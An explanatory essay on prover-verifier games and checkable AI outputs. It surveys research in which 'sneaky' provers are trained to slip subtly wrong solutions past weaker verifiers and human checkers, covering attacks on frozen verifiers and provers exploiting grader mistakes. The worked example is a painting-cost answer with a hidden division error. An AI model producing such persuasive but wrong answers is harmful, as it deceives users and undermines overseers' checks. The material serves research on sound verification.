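Training on approval makes a model produce whatever its checker accepts. That is what a rater wants if the checker accepts only certificates, so some researchers have trained the checker along with the model. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks against each other in a *prover-verifier game*. The prover processes the whole problem and sends a message. The verifier, which is too limited to solve the problem alone, then answers yes or no. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for every "yes", whether or not it is correct.

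When the right answer is yes, training rewards both networks if the prover sends evidence the verifier can confirm. When the right answer is no, training rewards the prover only if the verifier wrongly accepts its evidence, so the verifier gets practice at rejecting bad evidence.

In one task, the verifier must decide whether a 10-by-10-pixel image contains a blue plus sign, but it can process only part of the image. After training, the prover sends the location of the blue plus if there is one. If there isn't, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects that patch.

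### Why the verifier has to move first

A player in this game moves by choosing a strategy, which is represented by a network's weights. When one player moves first and anticipates the other's best reply, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and only the prover knows which. The prover can send a genuine photo of the coin or a blank page. The verifier states a probability of heads, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the prover does best when the probability is high.

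If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting a claim of heads only when a photo shows heads. The check is complete because the prover's best reply is to send the photo whenever the coin shows heads, and it is sound because no reply can convince the verifier when the coin shows tails.

If the prover moves first, it does better by committing to blank pages. The verifier then gets no information and assigns heads a probability of 50% every time, so the prover's loss is 0.69. If the prover had committed to photos, the verifier could have assigned heads 99% when the result was heads and 1% when it was tails, and the prover's average loss would have been 2.31. The average probability of heads is 50% either way, but the logarithm makes the prover's loss very large when the verifier is nearly certain of tails. Anil and colleagues call this failure *flood-the-zone*, after the tactic of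 spreading so much misinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

They analysed all eight orders in which the prover and the verifier can choose their strategies and the problem can appear.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses before the prover and before the problem appears | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound proof system, and every such system is an equilibrium |
| Both choose at once, then the problem appears | Every such system is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
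| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then the problem appears | The prover avoids sending information |
| The problem appears before the verifier chooses | The verifier picks the right answer to that one problem and needs no evidence |

Soundness concerns every possible reply to a fixed check. A game in which the verifier moves first has the same structure, because the verifier fixes the check and the prover then chooses a reply. If some reply could get a false claim past the check, the prover would give that reply, so the verifier would have done better to choose another check. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge commits to a rule before the lawyer speaks for the same reason.

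The proof assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound check available and that both sides find their best moves, but real training only adjusts the networks in small steps. Anil and colleagues also aimed for the simultaneous equilibrium, because the verifier-first one takes a lot of computation to find, and then tested whether the resulting verifier was sound.

High accuracy during training wouldn't have settled this, since the verifier might have learned to recognize the prover's habits instead of checking its evidence. So they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, or directly searched for messages that it would accept. In the blue-plus task, the verifier still rejected at least 99% of the false cases. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper mostly calls these figures precision, but the captions of its tables call them specificity,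 which is the only reading that fits the rest of the results.)

### More questions and more provers

With a single message, the game can verify only claims in NP. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares this game with other protocols, including two that it introduces.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages from each prover | Claims it can check in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | One | NP |
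| Merlin–Arthur classifiers | 2 | One | MA, a version of NP with a randomized check |
| Debate | 2 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers that can't communicate | 2 | Many | NEXP, which allows exponentially long certificates |

They also show that the equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game can stop matching proof systems when the players have a wider choice of strategies. Their own protocol restores the match by basing the rewards on the worst case instead of the average.

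Suppose two verifiers each judge 100 programs, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The first makes random mistakes, so it has a 10% chance of being wrong about any program. The second is always right about 90 of the programs and always wrong about the other ten. Their average losses are the same, but the worst-case loss is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. A majority verdict over several runs removes most of the first verifier's mistakes but none of the second's, and a prover that learns which programs fool the second can succeed every time.

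Nobody can measure the worst case over all possible problems from a finite sample. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on the average case is enough if the problems meet certain regularity conditions, but these don't always hold. Another option is to add an adversary that looks for the hardest problems. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments trained on the average case, without an adversary.

In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. Only the neural interactive proof with one prover helped the verifier, which became nearly perfect at the task. The task suits that protocol because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

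In the second experiment, the verifier judged whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Half the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The two neural interactive proof protocols beat a verifier trained alone by about 11% in accuracy. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each case ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer of these consistent failures than the verifier alone, and the version with two provers had the fewest.

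Part of the 11% probably came from a badly trained baseline. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the correct labels during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy hardly changed. The ten runs also used the provers from training, so they show persistent mistakes but not what a new prover could achieve.

### School mathematics in 45 seconds

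*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The OpenAI researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and school mathematics problems with known answers.

A model rewarded only for correct final answers became accurate, but its solutions grew longer. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

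The game used one prover with two sets of instructions. In the *helpful* role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the *sneaky* role for wrong ones. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers.
2. They froze it and trained the prover against it in both roles.
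3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material for the next round.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In a late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. A reader can catch the error by redoing the division, but may not do so in a hurry.

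In the main human test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those the model wrote before the game, although the prover now solved many more problems. But it solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to a later paper by Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

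The wrong solutions in that test were the helpful prover's unintended errors, so the test doesn't measure soundness for people. The only evidence on sneaky solutions is a pilot study in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell as the sneaky prover improved, which suggests that tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But everyone judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

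### Separating the answer from the explanation

In the 2024 experiment, the model found and justified its answer in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having another model write the justification, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a *solver* only to give correct answers and then froze it. A *translator* rewrote the solver's working for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

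| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the second and third rows had to be nearly the same. They show that translation preserves the answers, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people can check the result. The last row probably overstates the disadvantage of using a single prover. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm from the 2024 experiment. They also point out that their single prover had no chance to work out the problem before writing its explanation.

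One example raises doubts about how checkable the translations are. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculates 126 and then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation also calculates 126 but gives that as the answer. The faithful translation has become shorter by omitting the one step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

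The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those the faithful translator had to explain a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that, in their theory, both roles try to trick the verifier in these cases. Their experimental reward does penalize a wrong translation that scores above average with the verifier, but it penalizes one that scores below average even more. A clear translation is therefore not a sign that the answer is right.

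### When a pass means persuasion

A learned verifier is trained against only some provers, and another prover may find evidence that fools it. A high pass rate can then mean that the prover has learned to persuade the verifier. Even the formal definition that Kirchner and colleagues use requires soundness only against provers from the same family of models, and they say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all of these provers.

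In their own experiments, one version of the reward made the helpful and sneaky solutions so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart. Since most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones were wrong, a verifier could do well by recognizing the style without checking the mathematics. Verifiers trained this way did not become steadily harder to fool. Under the reward the researchers preferred, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

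One remedy is to attack the verifier with new provers. Kirchner and colleagues froze each verifier and trained sneaky provers against it with three different rewards. Attacks on verifiers from later rounds generally took more training steps to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training computation. Smaller verifiers, with a thousandth of the prover's training computation, remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last round tested. These results measure how much work it takes to find a successful attack, but they don't give a value for the soundness error s.

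The method trains a capable model to mislead a weaker one, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this skill could also be used to manipulate people.

Another remedy is to test people who took no part in the training. In a comparison experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. The verifier became harder to fool over repeated rounds, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study, so it is weak evidence, but it is still a reason to measure people's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from the verifier's. A better test would mix helpful and sneaky solutions from all rounds in random order, with the same time limit for each.

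### A check that training can't change

The remaining remedy is to train only the prover and keep the verifier unchanged. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier program with a proven soundness error of at most s for every question and every prover, so training the prover can't weaken the guarantee.

The model has to learn completeness, and may learn it imperfectly. Its *verifiability* is the share of questions, drawn from a stated distribution, for which it gives an answer and proves it to the verifier. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model is right on at least β − s of the questions. With a verifiability of 90% and a soundness error of 1%, that is at least 89%. This figure is an average over the distribution, so it can fall if users ask different kinds of questions. Users can still rely on the verifier's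 check of each individual answer, because the soundness guarantee doesn't depend on which questions they ask.

Amit and colleagues train a small model to find the largest number that divides two given numbers and to prove its answer. For 60 and 42, the answer is 6. As with 1,071 and 462 earlier, the proof can be two whole numbers, a and b, for which 60a + 42b = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers.

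| Answer | a and b | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 and 3 | −120 + 126 = 6, and 6 divides both numbers | Accept |
| 6 | 2 and −3 | 120 − 126 = −6 | Reject |
| 12 | Any | 12 doesn't divide 42 | Reject |
| 3 | Any | 60a + 42b is always a multiple of 6 | Reject |

In the second row, the answer is right but the proof is wrong, and more training can correct the proof. No amount of training can get the last two answers accepted, so s is 0.

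Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train the prover. In *transcript learning*, the prover imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. They suggest starting with transcript learning because the second method can't improve a prover whose attempts are never accepted.

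Transcripts can be hard to collect if proofs are hard to find, but sometimes a trainer can work backwards. The Pratt certificate for 474,397,531 requires the prime factors of the number before it, and factoring large numbers is slow. A trainer can instead choose the factors first, such as 2, 3, 5 and three copies of 251, then multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A few attempts usually produce a prime whose certificate is easy to complete. This works for training only if the problems made this way resemble the ones the model will face later.

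Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of their second method. Some of these rewards only compare the final answer with a stored one, which users don't have. Kirchner and colleagues used such a reward for the model whose solutions became unintelligible. For users to have something to check, the reward has to depend on a proof that they can check too.

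### Tasks without exact answers

The learned verifiers in these experiments all needed problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on such problems will also be clear on others, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to tasks that have no single right answer but still have a measurable error. The verifier must accept a proven exact answer and reject any answer whose error is above a set limit, whatever the prover does. It may accept or reject answers in between. If the task is to count the primes up to 1,024 and the limit is 5, the verifier must accept a proven 172 and reject 180, but may accept or reject 173.

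Written mathematical proofs are harder to grade, because a proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true. Without a formal version, a trainer needs a person or a model to grade each proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models as graders, taking the correct verdicts mainly from Athena, a proof-checking program. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. The paper found no sign that models favour their own work. But a grader that misjudges about 8% to 19% of ordinary proofs makes plenty of mistakes that a prover rewarded by that grader could exploit.

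Asking the grader several times doesn't remove mistakes it makes every time. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measures how often a model's repeated verdicts on a proof all agree. For two open models, agreement fell slowly as the number of verdicts rose to seven. The paper's grading instructions also split the judgment into narrower questions, such as whether a proof by induction establishes its first case. Each question is easier to check than the whole proof, but a model still has to answer it.

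Some questions, such as whether a summary is fair, have no stored answer and no agreed measure of error. A trainer can still use fixed checks for some parts, such as whether each quotation matches its source. The rest of the reward has to come from human judgments or a model of them, and the prover can learn to exploit mistakes in either.
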